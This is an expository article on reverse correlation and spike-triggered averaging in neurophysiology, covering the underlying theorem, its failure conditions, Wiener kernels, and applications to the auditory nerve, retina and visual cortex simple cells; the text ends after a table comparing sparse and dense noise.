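# Reverse correlation in neurophysiology and in the analysis of artificial neural networks

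## What reverse correlation is and when it works

Reverse correlation is a method for finding which features of its input a system responds to. An experimenter feeds the system random stimuli and averages the ones that came just before a response. Features that don't affect the response vary randomly across these stimuli and cancel out in the average, leaving the features that helped cause it. The method entered neuroscience in the 1960s through research on hearing, then spread to vision, to experiments in which people judge noisy pictures, and to artificial neural networks.

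### Many inputs, one output

A neuron in the visual system is affected by light from many points of a scene over the last fraction of a second. Its output is a train of brief electrical pulses, or spikes, whose rate rises and falls. Experimenters want to know how much light at each point affects this rate, and whether it raises or lowers it. Traditionally, they showed spots, bars and gratings and counted the spikes for each. *Characterization of Neural Responses with Stochastic Stimuli* (Simoncelli, Paninski and colleagues, 2004) describes two problems with this procedure. The experimenter has to know roughly what drives the neuron before choosing the stimuli, and knowing that a neuron prefers one grating to another is not enough to predict its response to an arbitrary image.

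Testing every possible stimulus is also impractical. *Spike-triggered neural characterization* (Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues, 2006) illustrates the method with a stimulus of eight pixels over six time steps, or 48 numbers. Even if each number could take only two values, there would be 2⁴⁸ possible stimuli, about 280 trillion. Reverse correlation avoids this problem by combining random stimuli with a simple model of the cell.

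We can write a stimulus as a list of d numbers, x = (x₁, …, x_d). Each number is the brightness of one pixel at one moment, measured as a deviation from the average, so zero is mid-grey. The *stimulus ensemble* is the probability distribution from which the experimenter draws x. The ensemble is *white noise* if the numbers are uncorrelated and have the same variance σ². It is *Gaussian white noise* if each number is also drawn independently from a bell curve. On a screen, this looks much like the snow on an untuned television.

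A *filter* is a list of weights w, one for each value in the stimulus x. Its output is the weighted sum w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. A neuron's *receptive field* is the part of the stimulus that affects it, together with the weight of each point, so the non-zero entries of w describe the field. In a *linear-nonlinear model*, the response is g(w·x), where g is a fixed function of one variable. For a spiking neuron, g(w·x) is the expected number of spikes, and the actual number is random. In this model, only g can represent nonlinear behaviour, such as a neuron staying silent below a threshold, being unable to fire at a negative rate, and levelling off under strong stimulation.

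The *spike-triggered average*, or STA, is the sum of the stimuli that preceded spikes, divided by the number of spikes. A stimulus followed by two spikes counts twice. If the output is a graded number instead of a spike count, the equivalent average is the sum of the stimuli, each multiplied by the output it produced, divided by the sum of the outputs.

The "reverse" in the name refers to the order of the calculation. To correlate stimulus and response at a delay of, say, 50 milliseconds, one can go through the stimuli in order, multiply each by the response 50 milliseconds later, and add up the products. Or one can go through the responses and look 50 milliseconds back for the stimulus. Ringach and Shapley (2004), in *Reverse correlation in neurophysiology*, point out that the products are the same either way, so forward and reverse correlation give the same sum. The only advantage of working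 backwards is that it takes less computation for a spiking neuron, since most moments contain no spike and contribute nothing. In one simulation by Schwartz and colleagues, 50,000 stimuli led to 1,891 spikes, so working backwards takes 1,891 additions instead of 50,000 multiplications. The saving disappears for a cell with a smoothly varying voltage.

*A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses* (Chichilnisky, 2001) also describes some practical advantages of random stimuli. Strong and weak stimuli alternate so quickly that the cell does not adapt to either. If its sensitivity drifts during the recording, the drift affects all stimuli about equally. The same flickering screen can be used to study every neuron under the electrodes at once, whereas an experimenter who centres a bar on one cell's receptive field has to start again for the next cell. One disadvantage is that experimenters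 can't tell much by watching the spikes come in and have to rely on the average.

### The theorem

Averages of this kind might seem to suit only linear systems, and neurons are not linear. The central result is that, with the right noise, the nonlinearity does not matter for the direction of the answer. If x is Gaussian white noise with variance σ² and the response is g(w·x), then

E[x·g(w·x)] = σ² · E[g′(w·x)] · w

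where E stands for the average over the ensemble and g′ for the slope of g. The left side is the STA multiplied by the mean response. The right side is a single number multiplied by w. So the STA points along w: its entries stand in the same proportions as the weights, whatever g may be, as long as the number in front is not zero.

The proof needs little more than a picture. Split every stimulus into two parts, one along the direction of w and one at right angles to it. Call the filter output u = w·x. Then x = (u/|w|²)·w + r, where r is the perpendicular part. The response depends on u alone, so r has no influence on it. Now take some stimulus and reflect it across the line through w, which keeps u and turns r into −r. The mirror image has the same length as the original, and under Gaussian white noise stimuli of equal length are equally probable. It also produces the same average response.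 The two perpendicular parts therefore enter the sum with equal weight and opposite sign, and they cancel. Since every stimulus has such a partner, only the part along w survives:

E[x·g(u)] = w · E[u·g(u)] / |w|²

This is the argument by which Chichilnisky shows that the STA is proportional to w. Nothing in it is peculiar to the bell curve, only the equal probability of stimuli of equal length. The Gaussian form comes in at the last step, where integration by parts turns E[u·g(u)] into σ²|w|²·E[g′(u)] and gives the formula above. (If g jumps, as at a sharp threshold, its slope there is infinite, and it is easier to compute E[u·g(u)] directly.)

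The result for Gaussian inputs is known as Bussgang's theorem. *Crosscorrelation Functions of Amplitude-Distorted Gaussian Signals* (Bussgang, 1952) proved that when one of two correlated Gaussian signals passes through a distorting device, such as an overloaded amplifier, their cross-correlation changes only by a constant factor. For a neuron, let one signal be the brightness of pixel i and the other the filter output w·x. Their covariance is σ²wᵢ. The function g is the distorting device, so it multiplies this covariance by a constant that is the same for every pixel. This is another way to show that the STA is proportional to w. Bussgang also suggested clipping one signal to two levels, so that a correlating machine only has to pass or block the other signal instead of multiplying the two. Computing an STA likewise requires no multiplication, because spikes determine only whether each stimulus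 is added to the sum.

Suppose a unit receives two pixels with weights w = (0.6, 0.8), so that |w| = 1, and fires whenever w·x is above zero. Under Gaussian noise of unit variance, the filter output u = w·x follows a standard normal distribution, and its average over positive values is √(2/π), about 0.80. The part of the stimulus perpendicular to w averages to zero. The STA is therefore 0.80·w = (0.48, 0.64), which has the same 3:4 ratio between pixels as the weights. The constant agrees with Bussgang's table, which gives 0.399 for a device that switches on at zero; dividing by the spike probability of one half yields 0.80. If the unit fires only when w·x exceeds 2, the STA grows to 2.37·w but keeps the same direction.

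Once the STA has supplied w, one can estimate g by computing the filter output for every stimulus, sorting the outputs into narrow bins, and dividing the number of spikes in each bin by the number of stimuli in it. Simoncelli and colleagues recover both w and g for a simulated neuron in this way from 20,000 stimuli and 950 spikes. No method can recover the overall size of w, because doubling every weight and halving the sensitivity of g leaves all predictions unchanged. The main advantage over the older Wiener series, a polynomial expansion of the response, is that g can have any shape, whereas the Wiener series needs many terms for even a simple S-shaped curve.

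### What has to hold, and what happens when it does not

The theorem rests on three conditions:

- The stimulus ensemble is *spherically symmetric*, meaning that any two stimuli of the same length |x| are equally probable.
- The response depends on x only through the single number w·x.
- The function g is not symmetric about zero.

Experimenters control only the ensemble, and mistakes are easiest to make there because white noise need not be spherically symmetric. Many experiments use pixels that are either black or white. These pixels can be uncorrelated and have equal variance, but with two pixels the possible stimuli are the four corners of a square, which lack the symmetry of a circle. Suppose the weights are w = (2, 1). The table shows the calculations for two units with these weights. One fires whenever w·x is positive, and the other has a rate equal to w·x when that is positive and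 zero otherwise (half-wave rectification).

| Stimulus | w·x | Response of the threshold unit | Response of the rectifying unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| (+1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (−1, +1) | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| **STA** | | **(1, 0)** | **(1, 0.5)** |

For the threshold unit the STA is (1, 0), as if the second pixel had no weight. The true direction is about 27 degrees away. More data will not help, since these are the exact averages. A better analysis of the same data will not help either, because units with weights (2, 0.1), (2, 1) and (2, 1.9) respond identically to all four stimuli and so cannot be distinguished by this experiment.

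Reverse correlation recovers the correct weights for the rectifying unit, consistent with Chichilnisky's remark that binary stimuli are safe to use with linear and half-wave-rectified neurons. This works because a half-wave rectifier is the sum of a linear function, u/2, and a symmetric function, |u|/2. The symmetric part responds equally to x and −x, so those contributions cancel, and the linear part gives the correct weights under any white noise.

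Stimuli other than binary pixels can also bias the STA. Schwartz and colleagues simulate a neuron with a single filter and an S-shaped g. With "sparse" noise, where one pixel at a time departs from grey, the STA is biased towards one of the coordinate axes. With pixels drawn from a uniform distribution, it is biased towards a corner of the stimulus space. Longer recordings do not remove either bias.

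How much this bias matters in a real experiment depends on the cell. Experimenters like binary noise because its higher contrast produces more spikes. If the neuron's input sums many successive frames, then by the central limit theorem the sum is close to Gaussian whatever the single frames look like, and the bias shrinks. Chichilnisky relies on this argument to defend binary stimuli in some cases. The argument fails when a few pixels have most of the weight, as in the table. Since no one knows g beforehand, Schwartz and colleagues advise a control run with spherically symmetric noise, which seems sensible.

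The assumption that a neuron's response depends on the output of a single filter is never quite true. If several filters feed the response, the STA is a blend of them. Schwartz and colleagues simulate a neuron with four filters, each tuned to a bar at a different angle. The neuron sets negative filter outputs to zero, squares the rest and adds the results. Its STA has a roughly round centre with an opposing surround and no preferred angle, so it resembles none of the four filters. With a symmetric stimulus ensemble, the STA is still guaranteed to lie somewhere in the space that the filters span.

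The condition also fails when a neuron's firing depends on its own recent spikes. For a short refractory period after each spike, another spike is impossible or unlikely, whatever the stimulus. Simoncelli and colleagues simulated a neuron with one filter and a more realistic spike mechanism, in which charge builds up, leaks away and resets after a spike. The STA was a distorted version of the filter, mostly in its timing. Ringach and Shapley add that a device that fires at the instant its input crosses a threshold follows a different formula. Such a device responds to the change in its input as well as to its level.

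The STA vanishes when the slope of g averages to zero. This happens with g(u) = u², whose slope is 2u. For every stimulus that makes the unit fire, the photographic negative makes it fire just as much, and the two average to plain grey. Complex cells in the visual cortex behave much like this, so when the mean of the stimuli before spikes is uninformative, researchers look at their variance (spike-triggered covariance). If g has an offset, as in g(u) = (u + 1)², the average slope is 2 and the STA shows the filter again.

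The exact condition is that E[u·g(u)] must not be zero, and a symmetric g is the common way of violating it. But a unit that fired when u was between 0.5 and 1 or below −1.6 would also have an STA of almost zero under unit-variance noise, although its g is far from symmetric. This unit is contrived, but it shows why a flat STA is poor evidence that a neuron does not respond to the stimulus.

### Correlated stimuli

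The noise does not have to be white, provided that it is Gaussian and the experimenter corrects for the correlations. Let C be the covariance matrix of the stimuli, which lists how strongly each pair of values varies together. The theorem then gives an STA proportional to C·w rather than w, so each pixel's value in the STA also reflects the weights of the pixels correlated with it. Suppose a unit weights only the first of two pixels, w = (1, 0), and the pixels have unit variance and a correlation of 0.8. The STA is then proportional to (1, 0.8). The second pixel appears to matter a good deal, solely because it tends to be bright when the first one is.

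Multiplying the STA by the inverse of C, which is called *whitening*, removes the contamination and returns (1, 0). Equivalently, one can transform the stimuli so that they become uncorrelated, compute the STA, and map the result back to the original pixels. Chichilnisky warns that if a matrix M made the stimuli symmetric, the last step uses the transpose of M, not its inverse. The procedure works for any *elliptically* symmetric ensemble, meaning one that a linear transformation can make spherical.

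Whitening is equivalent to ordinary least-squares regression. Dayan and Abbott (2000), in *Neural Encoding II*, derive the linear filter that predicts the firing rate with the smallest mean squared error. This filter is the correlation between stimulus and response, with the same correction for correlations within the stimulus. For white noise, the correction is just division by σ². Fitting a linear model to a neuron with a threshold therefore still recovers the direction of w if the stimuli are Gaussian, even though the model is wrong.

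Whitening has two limitations. In the example, the pixels rarely differ from each other, so the data contain little information about the contrast between them. The stimuli have a variance of 1.8 along the direction (1, 1) and only 0.2 along (1, −1), so the whitened estimate is three times as noisy along (1, −1). The more serious limitation is that whitening corrects only for covariance. The binary pixels in the table were already uncorrelated, so whitening leaves them unchanged, and regression on those data gives the second pixel of the threshold unit a weight of zero, as the STA did.

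### How many spikes it takes

Even with a perfect ensemble, the STA of a finite recording is the true one plus noise. Each stimulus value has a standard deviation of σ, so an average over n spikes leaves an error of about σ/√n in each pixel. Over d pixels these errors combine into a vector of length

σ·√(d/n)

A picture of 28 by 28 pixels has d = 784. After 10,000 spikes, with σ = 1, the error has a length of 0.28. The unit that fires whenever w·x is above zero has an STA of length 0.80 if |w| = 1, so the estimated filter points roughly 19 degrees away from the true one. The estimate is recognisable but visibly grainy. Each noise image that made the unit fire has a length of about 28, and its component along the filter is only 0.80 on average, so a person looking through these images would not see the filter in them.

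Paninski (2003), in *Convergence properties of three spike-triggered analysis techniques*, derived exact rates of convergence for the STA. Schwartz and colleagues take from that work the rule that the error in angle falls as √(d/n), multiplied by a factor that grows as the signal weakens. This factor can easily outweigh √(d/n). For example, if a unit fires with a probability of 55 per cent when w·x is positive and 45 per cent when it is negative, its STA is 0.08·w, a tenth of the length in the example above. After 10,000 spikes, the noise is three and a half times as long as the signal. The unit needs a million spikes, a hundred times as many, to reach the same 19-degree error as in the earlier example.

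Schwartz and colleagues give a rule of thumb, based on recordings in the primary visual cortex, of at least 100 spikes per stimulus dimension. Chichilnisky considers a colour display with 256 pixels and a cell whose response depends on the last 15 frames. With three colour values per pixel in each frame, the stimulus has 11,520 dimensions. By the rule of thumb, the experiment needs more than a million spikes, which take 16 hours to record from a neuron that fires 20 times a second. Larger pixels reduce the number of dimensions but give a coarser filter. Smaller pixels add dimensions and also make the cell fire less, because fine-grained noise blurs to grey within the receptive field.

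To test whether an STA is more than noise, Schwartz and colleagues shift the spike train by a random amount relative to the stimuli and recompute the average. The shift preserves the patterns within the spike train but destroys its relation to the stimulus. Repeating this a thousand times gives the distribution of vector lengths that an STA has by chance, and the real STA must be longer than about 95 per cent of them. An STA may fail this test because the recording was too short or because g is symmetric. More spikes will reveal the filter only in the first case.

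## The auditory nerve and the retina, where the method began

In the inner ear, sound shakes the basilar membrane, a strip of tissue on which each frequency causes the strongest vibration at a different place. Hair cells along the strip turn the vibration into electrical signals, and the fibres of the auditory nerve carry these to the brain as spikes. Each fibre is most sensitive to one frequency, its *best frequency*. A fibre's spikes vary each time a sound is repeated, so physiologists usually played the same click or tone many times and averaged the responses. Eggermont, Johannesma and Aertsen (1983), in *Reverse-correlation methods in auditory research*, call this the more familiar approach. Between 1967 and 1969, Egbert de Boer of the University of Amsterdam published a series of papers on reverse correlation, which averages the sounds instead.

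De Boer and Kuyper (1968) worked out in *Triggered Correlation* how to do this with an average-response computer, a laboratory machine that adds up many stretches of a signal. The machine needs a pulse to align each stretch with the others. Ordinarily the pulse marks the start of a stimulus, and the machine averages the responses. De Boer and Kuyper instead took the pulses from one of the two signals they wanted to correlate, which is why they called the method triggered correlation. If the pulses are spikes and the other signal is noise, the machine computes the STA.

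### A filter that rings

In *Frequency glides in the impulse responses of auditory-nerve fibers*, Carney, McDuffy and Shekhter (1999) applied the method to recordings from 214 fibres in 13 anaesthetised cats. The recordings typically used 40 repetitions of the same 0.8-second noise at each loudness. The average sound before a spike oscillates at roughly the fibre's best frequency, growing over a few cycles and then fading.

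Researchers interpret this wave as the ear's frequency filter. After a click, each place on the basilar membrane rings at its own pitch, much like a struck bell. This ringing is its *impulse response*. If the membrane is still moving three milliseconds after a click, then its movement at any moment depends partly on the sound three milliseconds earlier. The impulse response therefore also gives the weights that the filter applies to past sound. Under Gaussian noise, the STA read backwards from the spike is proportional to the impulse response. Its Fourier transform shows how strongly the filter passes each frequency.

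The results agree with simpler measurements. For very quiet noise, the peak of the spectrum lies at the frequency of the faintest tone that excites the fibre. Responses to clicks in the same fibres also match the averages. But the averages contain details that a tuning curve lacks. Carney and colleagues found that the frequency of the ringing rises over time in fibres with best frequencies above 1,500 Hz, falls in those below 750 Hz, and stays nearly constant in between, whereas earlier models had kept it fixed. The wave's zero crossings hardly moved in time between 20 and 80 decibels, although the bandwidth and gain of the filter changed.

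### Why high frequencies fail

The method requires *phase locking*, meaning that the fibre tends to fire at the same point in each cycle of the sound, so the stretches of noise before different spikes line up. Fibres with high best frequencies also fire more when the noise is strong at their frequency, but their spikes fall anywhere in the cycle. Crests in some stretches therefore cancel troughs in others, and the average is flat.

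Grashuis (1974), in *The Pre-Event Stimulus Ensemble*, puts the limit of reverse correlation at a timing uncertainty of about half a period to one period of the best frequency. Suppose the time between a sound and its spike follows a bell curve with a standard deviation s of 0.1 milliseconds. Averaging then multiplies the amplitude of a wave of frequency f by exp(−2π²f²s²), which leaves 95 per cent at 500 Hz, 45 per cent at 2,000 Hz and 4 per cent at 4,000 Hz.

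Carney and colleagues place the practical limit for auditory nerve fibres at about 4,000 Hz. One stage further into the brain, in the cat's cochlear nucleus, Grashuis found a flat STA for cells with best frequencies above 3,000 Hz and for some cells with much lower ones. These cells still respond to the noise's energy near their best frequency, but a sound wave and its upside-down copy have the same energy, so the two cancel in the STA.

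### Firing at a threshold

The timing of spikes also matters if a neuron fires at the exact instant its input crosses a threshold. Let y(t) be the filter output, with mean zero and standard deviation σ_y, and let θ be the threshold. Let C(τ) be the correlation between y and the noise τ earlier, which is what the experimenter wants. If the neuron fires whenever y rises through θ, Gaussian noise gives an average stimulus of

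(θ/σ_y²)·C(τ) + (1.25/s)·C′(τ)

where s is now the standard deviation of the slope of y, and C′ is the derivative of C. We know two things about y at such a spike: it equals θ, and it is rising. The first fact contributes the term in C. The second contributes the term in C′, because the slope at an upward crossing averages 1.25 s instead of zero.

If the device also fires when y falls through θ, the rising and falling slopes cancel and only C remains. De Boer and Kuyper also found that triggering on crossings in both directions gives the true correlation for Gaussian signals, while triggering in one direction adds an error that depends on the derivative. So the different formula that Ringach and Shapley warn about applies to one-way crossings, which are the more plausible case for a neuron.

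For a sharply tuned fibre, the distortion is limited. The derivative of a ringing wave is nearly the same wave shifted by a quarter of a cycle, so the sum of the two has the correct frequency but the wrong timing. With a threshold one standard deviation above the mean, the timing is off by about a seventh of a cycle.

Real auditory fibres seem free of even this error. Eggermont and Smith (1988), in *White Noise Analysis of Non Linear Systems*, cite experiments from 1978 and 1983 in which fibres below 4,000 Hz gave an unbiased impulse response. This is probably because the chance of a spike is proportional to the voltage driving the fibre, with no exact crossing point. Using spikes instead of that voltage still lowers the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of 1.8.

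### White-noise light in the catfish retina

In the retina, light-sensitive cells pass signals through several layers to the ganglion cells, which send spikes to the brain. Horizontal cells, which connect neighbouring points early in this pathway, respond with a smoothly varying voltage. In 1972, Panos Marmarelis and Ken-Ichi Naka began publishing experiments that used white noise to analyse the catfish retina.

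Naka, Chan and Yasui (1979) recorded from horizontal cells while the brightness of a light fluctuated randomly around a fixed mean. These cells are nonlinear over the full range from dim to bright but approximately linear around any one mean level, so correlating voltage with light gives an impulse response for that level. Ringach and Shapley describe these impulse responses as slow, with a weak overshoot that indicates some adaptation even in the outer retina. The time course of the impulse response depended strongly on the mean light level. An impulse response measured at one level therefore poorly predicts the cell's behavior at another, and the change between levels measures how the retina adapts.

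The catfish researchers also wanted to describe the nonlinear part of the response, using terms from a series that the mathematician Norbert Wiener had built on an older one by Vito Volterra. According to Marmarelis (1972), this requires a system that does not change during the recording, noise of a suitable bandwidth, and a nonlinearity that a few terms can describe. The length of the recording and the system's memory also matter.

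### The Volterra and Wiener series

A Taylor series approximates a curve by a constant, a straight line, a parabola and so on. The *Volterra series* does the same for a system whose response y depends on many past inputs. If xᵢ is the brightness i time steps ago, then

y = a₀ + Σ aᵢxᵢ + Σ aᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + …

The constant a₀ is the response to a steady grey. The weights aᵢ form a linear filter. The weights aᵢⱼ describe how two inputs interact, for example when the response to a pair of flashes differs from the sum of the responses to each flash alone. The series continues with interactions among three or more inputs. Each set of weights is called a *kernel*.

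Correlation cannot pick out the Volterra kernels one at a time because the terms overlap. A system that computes x³ has no linear term, yet its output correlates with x. Wiener rearranged the series so that, under Gaussian white noise, the terms of each order are uncorrelated with those of every other order. To second order, with h for the new kernels, it is

y = h₀ + Σ hᵢxᵢ + (Σ hᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ − σ² Σ hᵢᵢ) + …

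The subtraction in brackets makes the second-order part average to zero. Marmarelis found Wiener's own way of measuring the kernels impractical and used cross-correlation instead, a procedure that Lee and Schetzen had published in 1965. It works in steps:

1. Average the response. This gives h₀.
2. Multiply the response by each input, average the products and divide by σ². This gives hᵢ.
3. Subtract h₀ from the response, multiply by each pair of inputs, average, and divide by 2σ⁴. This gives hᵢⱼ.

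The 2 is there because every pair appears in the sum twice, as xᵢxⱼ and as xⱼxᵢ. For a spiking neuron, each kernel has a simple meaning:

| Kernel | Formula | For a spiking neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroth | h₀ = E[y] | Mean number of spikes per time step |
| First | hᵢ = E[y·xᵢ]/σ² | The STA, multiplied by h₀/σ² |
| Second | hᵢⱼ = E[(y − h₀)·xᵢxⱼ]/(2σ⁴) | The mean of xᵢxⱼ before spikes minus its mean over all stimuli, multiplied by h₀/(2σ⁴) |

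The first Wiener kernel thus has the same shape as the STA. Unlike a Volterra kernel, it also depends on the strength of the noise. For example, a system that computes x − 0.1x³ flattens large inputs slightly. Its linear Volterra weight is always 1, but its first Wiener kernel is 1 − 0.3σ², which is 0.925 when σ = 0.5 and 0.7 when σ = 1. Eggermont and Smith report a similar dependence in hearing, where the measured impulse response decays faster under louder noise, so the filter is broader. They take this as strong evidence for a nonlinearity of at least third order.

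### What the second kernel added

The second kernel can reveal structure that is absent from the STA. Eggermont and Smith simulated a filter tuned to 2,000 Hz followed by a device that squares its output. The first kernel vanished, as expected for a symmetric nonlinearity, but the second kernel revealed the filter. When they put the squaring device before the filter, the first kernel nearly vanished, but the second kernel looked quite different, because this system responds whenever the sum or difference of two input frequencies equals 2,000 Hz. Hearing produces such sum and difference tones, so they concluded that the ear's filter probably does not come before its nonlinearity.

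Second-order correlation also does not require phase locking. A Fourier transform converts it into the average spectrogram before a spike, which gives the sound's energy at each frequency and time, regardless of phase. For one cell in the midbrain of the grass frog, 666 spikes were enough to show a sensitive region around 250 Hz, about 15 milliseconds before the spike. In two sets of recordings that Eggermont and Smith summarise, 107 cells gave usable spectrograms, of which 58 per cent had a single excitatory region and 21 per cent had two.

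Naka, Sakai and Ishii (1988), in *Generation and Transformation of Second-Order Nonlinearity in Catfish Retina*, used the first and second kernels to reconstruct a large part of the retinal cells' responses to white-noise light. The series succeeded here with the same kind of stimulus they had used to measure the kernels. Eggermont and Smith caution that such a description of a nonlinear system is strictly valid only for the test stimulus.

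### Why the series stalled

The number of terms grows too quickly with the order of the kernel. For a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, the first kernel has 784 weights. The second has one weight for every pair of pixels, including each pixel paired with itself, which makes 784 × 785 / 2 = 307,720. The third has over 80 million. A neuron firing 20 times a second would take more than four hours to produce one spike for each weight in the second kernel, and estimating those weights would require far more spikes than that.

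A sound, or a light that flickers uniformly, varies only in time, so with 100 time steps the second kernel has 5,050 weights, which is large but manageable. Even so, Fairhall, Burlingame and colleagues (2006), in *Selectivity for Multiple Stimulus Features in Retinal Ganglion Cells*, note that limited data restrict the series to second order in practice. They stimulated salamander retinas with uniform flicker and extracted a few important filters from the covariance of the stimuli before spikes, without trying to predict responses from a polynomial. This covariance is also the statistic behind the second kernel. Each of their 59 cells responded to between two and six features.

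Measuring higher-order kernels also requires better noise. Eggermont and Smith tested two commercial noise generators and a computer program. All three produced signals close enough to white for measuring a first kernel, but only the program's noise was good enough for the second, because the products of values at different times did not average out properly in the noise from the two machines.

A spiking threshold creates a different problem, since polynomials approximate sudden jumps badly. For the earlier unit that fires whenever its filter output u is above zero, under noise of unit variance, the Wiener series to second order is 0.5 + 0.40u. It predicts a firing probability of 1.7 at u = 3 and −0.7 at u = −3. Adding the third-order term changes both predictions to 0.5, although the unit always fires at u = 3 and never at u = −3. The series also predicts about 0.5 immediately above and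 below zero, however many terms it has, because polynomials are continuous.

Even a complete set of kernels cannot distinguish two mechanisms that produce the same output for every input. Suppose one cell squares its filter output u. In another circuit, one cell squares u when it is positive, a second squares it when it is negative, and a third adds the results. Both circuits compute u² for every stimulus, so their kernels are identical at every order. Kernels can still exclude some arrangements, as in the example of the squaring device and the filter. High-order kernels are also hard to interpret, and Chichilnisky cites this difficulty and the need for large data sets to explain why the approach has had limited practical benefit.

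### From flicker to images

Extending the first kernel from time to space was much easier. *A revised conception of visual receptive fields* (Sutter, 1975) used pseudorandom patterns to study the visual cortex of cats. According to Ringach and Shapley, Sutter recorded the position of a dot on an oscilloscope screen on one tape and the neuron's spikes on another, then played both tapes with a delay of a few milliseconds between them. Each spike triggered a camera pointed at the screen, and the exposures added up on one piece of film.

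The film added up the light it received, so places where the dot had often appeared before a spike were exposed more than average, and places where it had rarely appeared were exposed less. Sutter repeated the process with different delays to obtain a series of pictures showing how a neuron's sensitivity changed over space and time. The pictures showed the elongated regions responding to light or darkness that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had already mapped by hand. Ringach and Shapley believe this was the first calculation of its kind for a cortical cell. They also classify Sutter's stimulus as dense noise, in which every pixel varies all the time. That is hard to reconcile with a single dot, unless the dot moved so fast that the cell summed over many positions.

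Researchers soon made similar measurements in the retina. Yasui, Davis and Naka (1979), in *Spatio-Temporal Receptive Field Measurement of Retinal Neurons by Random Pattern Stimulation*, replaced the uniform flicker with patterns that varied randomly in space and time, and expressed the receptive fields as Wiener kernels. Hida and Naka (1982) recorded from catfish ganglion cells and added up the images that preceded each spike by the delay at which the response was strongest. Their maps showed receptive-field asymmetries that no one had been able to observe before.

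### Neurons that the method suits

All of these cells are what Ringach and Shapley call transducers. A transducer's activity has a resting level, changes in a fairly consistent way when a stimulus arrives, and returns to that level when the stimulus ends. Most sensory neurons below the cortex fit this description, as do some in sensory cortex. Ringach and Shapley hold that reverse correlation does not apply to cells whose responses depend on memory, decisions or action.

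The method tolerates some influences on firing other than the noise. If a cell also fires at random, independently of the noise, the extra spikes make the spike-triggered average smaller but leave its direction unchanged. The direction also stays the same if the animal's attention scales the response up and down independently of the noise. The difficulty is with cells whose firing doesn't depend on the recent stimulus. If a monkey has to remember a picture for several seconds, a cell may fire throughout the delay because of what the picture showed. Averaging the last 300 milliseconds of noise before each spike would give a flat result, however long the recording.

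## Simple and complex cells in the visual cortex

Signals from the retina pass through the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay deep in the brain, to the primary visual cortex (V1) at the back of the head. Many V1 neurons respond best to a bar or edge at one particular angle. Hubel and Wiesel divided them into two classes. The receptive field of a *simple cell* has separate strips where light excites the cell (ON regions) and where darkness does (OFF regions). A *complex cell* also prefers one angle, but it responds to bright and dark bars alike, almost anywhere in its receptive field. The STA maps a simple cell's receptive field well but is nearly flat for a complex cell, so for complex cells researchers study the variance of the stimuli before spikes instead of their mean.

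### Striped patches

Jones and Palmer (1987) mapped simple cells in cats by flashing small rectangular bars at random places in the receptive field. For each spike, they looked up where the bar had been 50 milliseconds earlier. The resulting maps show the parallel strips with a numerical weight at every point. Jones and Palmer could therefore test whether a formula describes them. They used the *Gabor function*, a patch of stripes that fades towards its edges:

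w(x, y) = A · exp(−x²/2a² − y²/2b²) · cos(2πfx + φ)

Here x runs across the stripes and y along them. The cosine produces the stripes, with f cycles per degree of visual angle, and the phase φ sets their position. The exponential is a smooth hill of widths a and b that makes the stripes fade away from the center. With φ = 0, a bright stripe lies in the middle between two dark ones. With φ = 90°, a bright and a dark stripe meet in the middle, which suits an edge. Including the patch's position and angle on the screen, the formula has eight adjustable numbers, whereas a 20-by-20-point map has 400.

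The Gabor functions fitted well, and the remaining errors had no spatial pattern. The phases were spread evenly over their range, so cells did not fall into a "bar" type and an "edge" type. Jones and Palmer concluded that the function is a reasonably accurate description of most spatial aspects of simple receptive fields, and that evolution had arrived at an optimal way of sampling images. Gabor functions have the best possible trade-off between locating something precisely, which requires a small patch, and measuring precisely how finely striped it is, which requires a patch with many stripes.

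The fit is good evidence for the shape of the receptive fields, but weaker evidence for why they have that shape. Other formulas, such as the difference between two bell curves, also give a bright strip with dark flanks. The Gabor function also has a drawback: with φ = 0, its weights don't add up to zero, so a cell with this filter would respond a little to a uniform brightening of the screen.

### Maps that change with the delay

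A map at one delay shows a receptive field at only one moment. DeAngelis, Ohzawa and Freeman (1993), in *Spatiotemporal Organization of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, mapped 233 simple cells over a range of delays, 91 from adult cats, 63 from eight-week-old kittens and 79 from four-week-old kittens. They rotated a 20 by 20 grid of positions to match each cell's preferred angle, then showed bars on it one at a time for 40 milliseconds each. Each bar was either brighter or darker than the background. One pass through all 800 combinations of position and brightness took 32 seconds. After 20 to 50 passes, each in a new random order, they had a few thousand spikes. For each position, they subtracted the number of spikes after dark bars from the number after bright bars.

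The bars typically measured 1.5 by 0.5 degrees. Smaller and briefer bars would have given sharper maps, but most cells do not respond to them. Kittens' cells were so unresponsive that the experimenters often used bars 15 to 20 degrees long and mapped only one spatial dimension.

Summing each map along its strips gives a plot with axes for position X and delay T. In some cells this plot is *separable*, meaning it equals a function of position multiplied by a function of delay, G(X)·H(T). Such a cell has a fixed pattern of strips that strengthens, usually reverses sign and fades. In other cells the strips are tilted in the plot, so the ON region shifts position as the delay changes. At some positions a bright bar excites the cell at one delay and a dark bar excites it at another, so the position cannot be classed as simply ON or OFF.

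A tilt makes a cell selective for direction. Suppose light at position 0 affects the cell most after 60 milliseconds, and light one degree to the right affects it most after 100 milliseconds. A bar moving left at 25 degrees per second crosses the right-hand position first and position 0 40 milliseconds later, so both effects arrive together. If the bar moves right at the same speed, the effects arrive 80 milliseconds apart. In examples from DeAngelis and colleagues, three cells with tilted maps strongly preferred one direction when tested with moving gratings, while three cells with separable maps had little preference.

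The timing also matures later than the spatial pattern. The arrangement of strips was adult-like at four weeks, and the size of the receptive field was adult-like at eight. But the delay at which the map was strongest averaged 114 milliseconds at four weeks and 91 at eight, compared with 68 in adults.

### Dense and sparse noise

The flashed bars are *sparse noise*, since each position is grey most of the time. In *dense noise*, every pixel changes on every frame, as in Sutter's cortical experiments or the catfish studies. Sparse noise is useful because a single bar is large enough to drive a cortical cell, while dense noise with fine pixels blurs to grey. Ringach and Shapley point out that the two give the same map for a linear cell but can give quite different maps for a nonlinear one.

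Here is a small example. A unit has weights w = (2, 1) and fires whenever w·x is above 1.5.

| Noise | Stimuli that make the unit fire | STA |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse: one pixel at +1 or −1, the other grey | (+1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Dense, binary | (+1, +1) | (1, 1) |
| Dense, Gaussian | All with 2x₁ + x₂ > 1.5 | (1.13, 0.57) |

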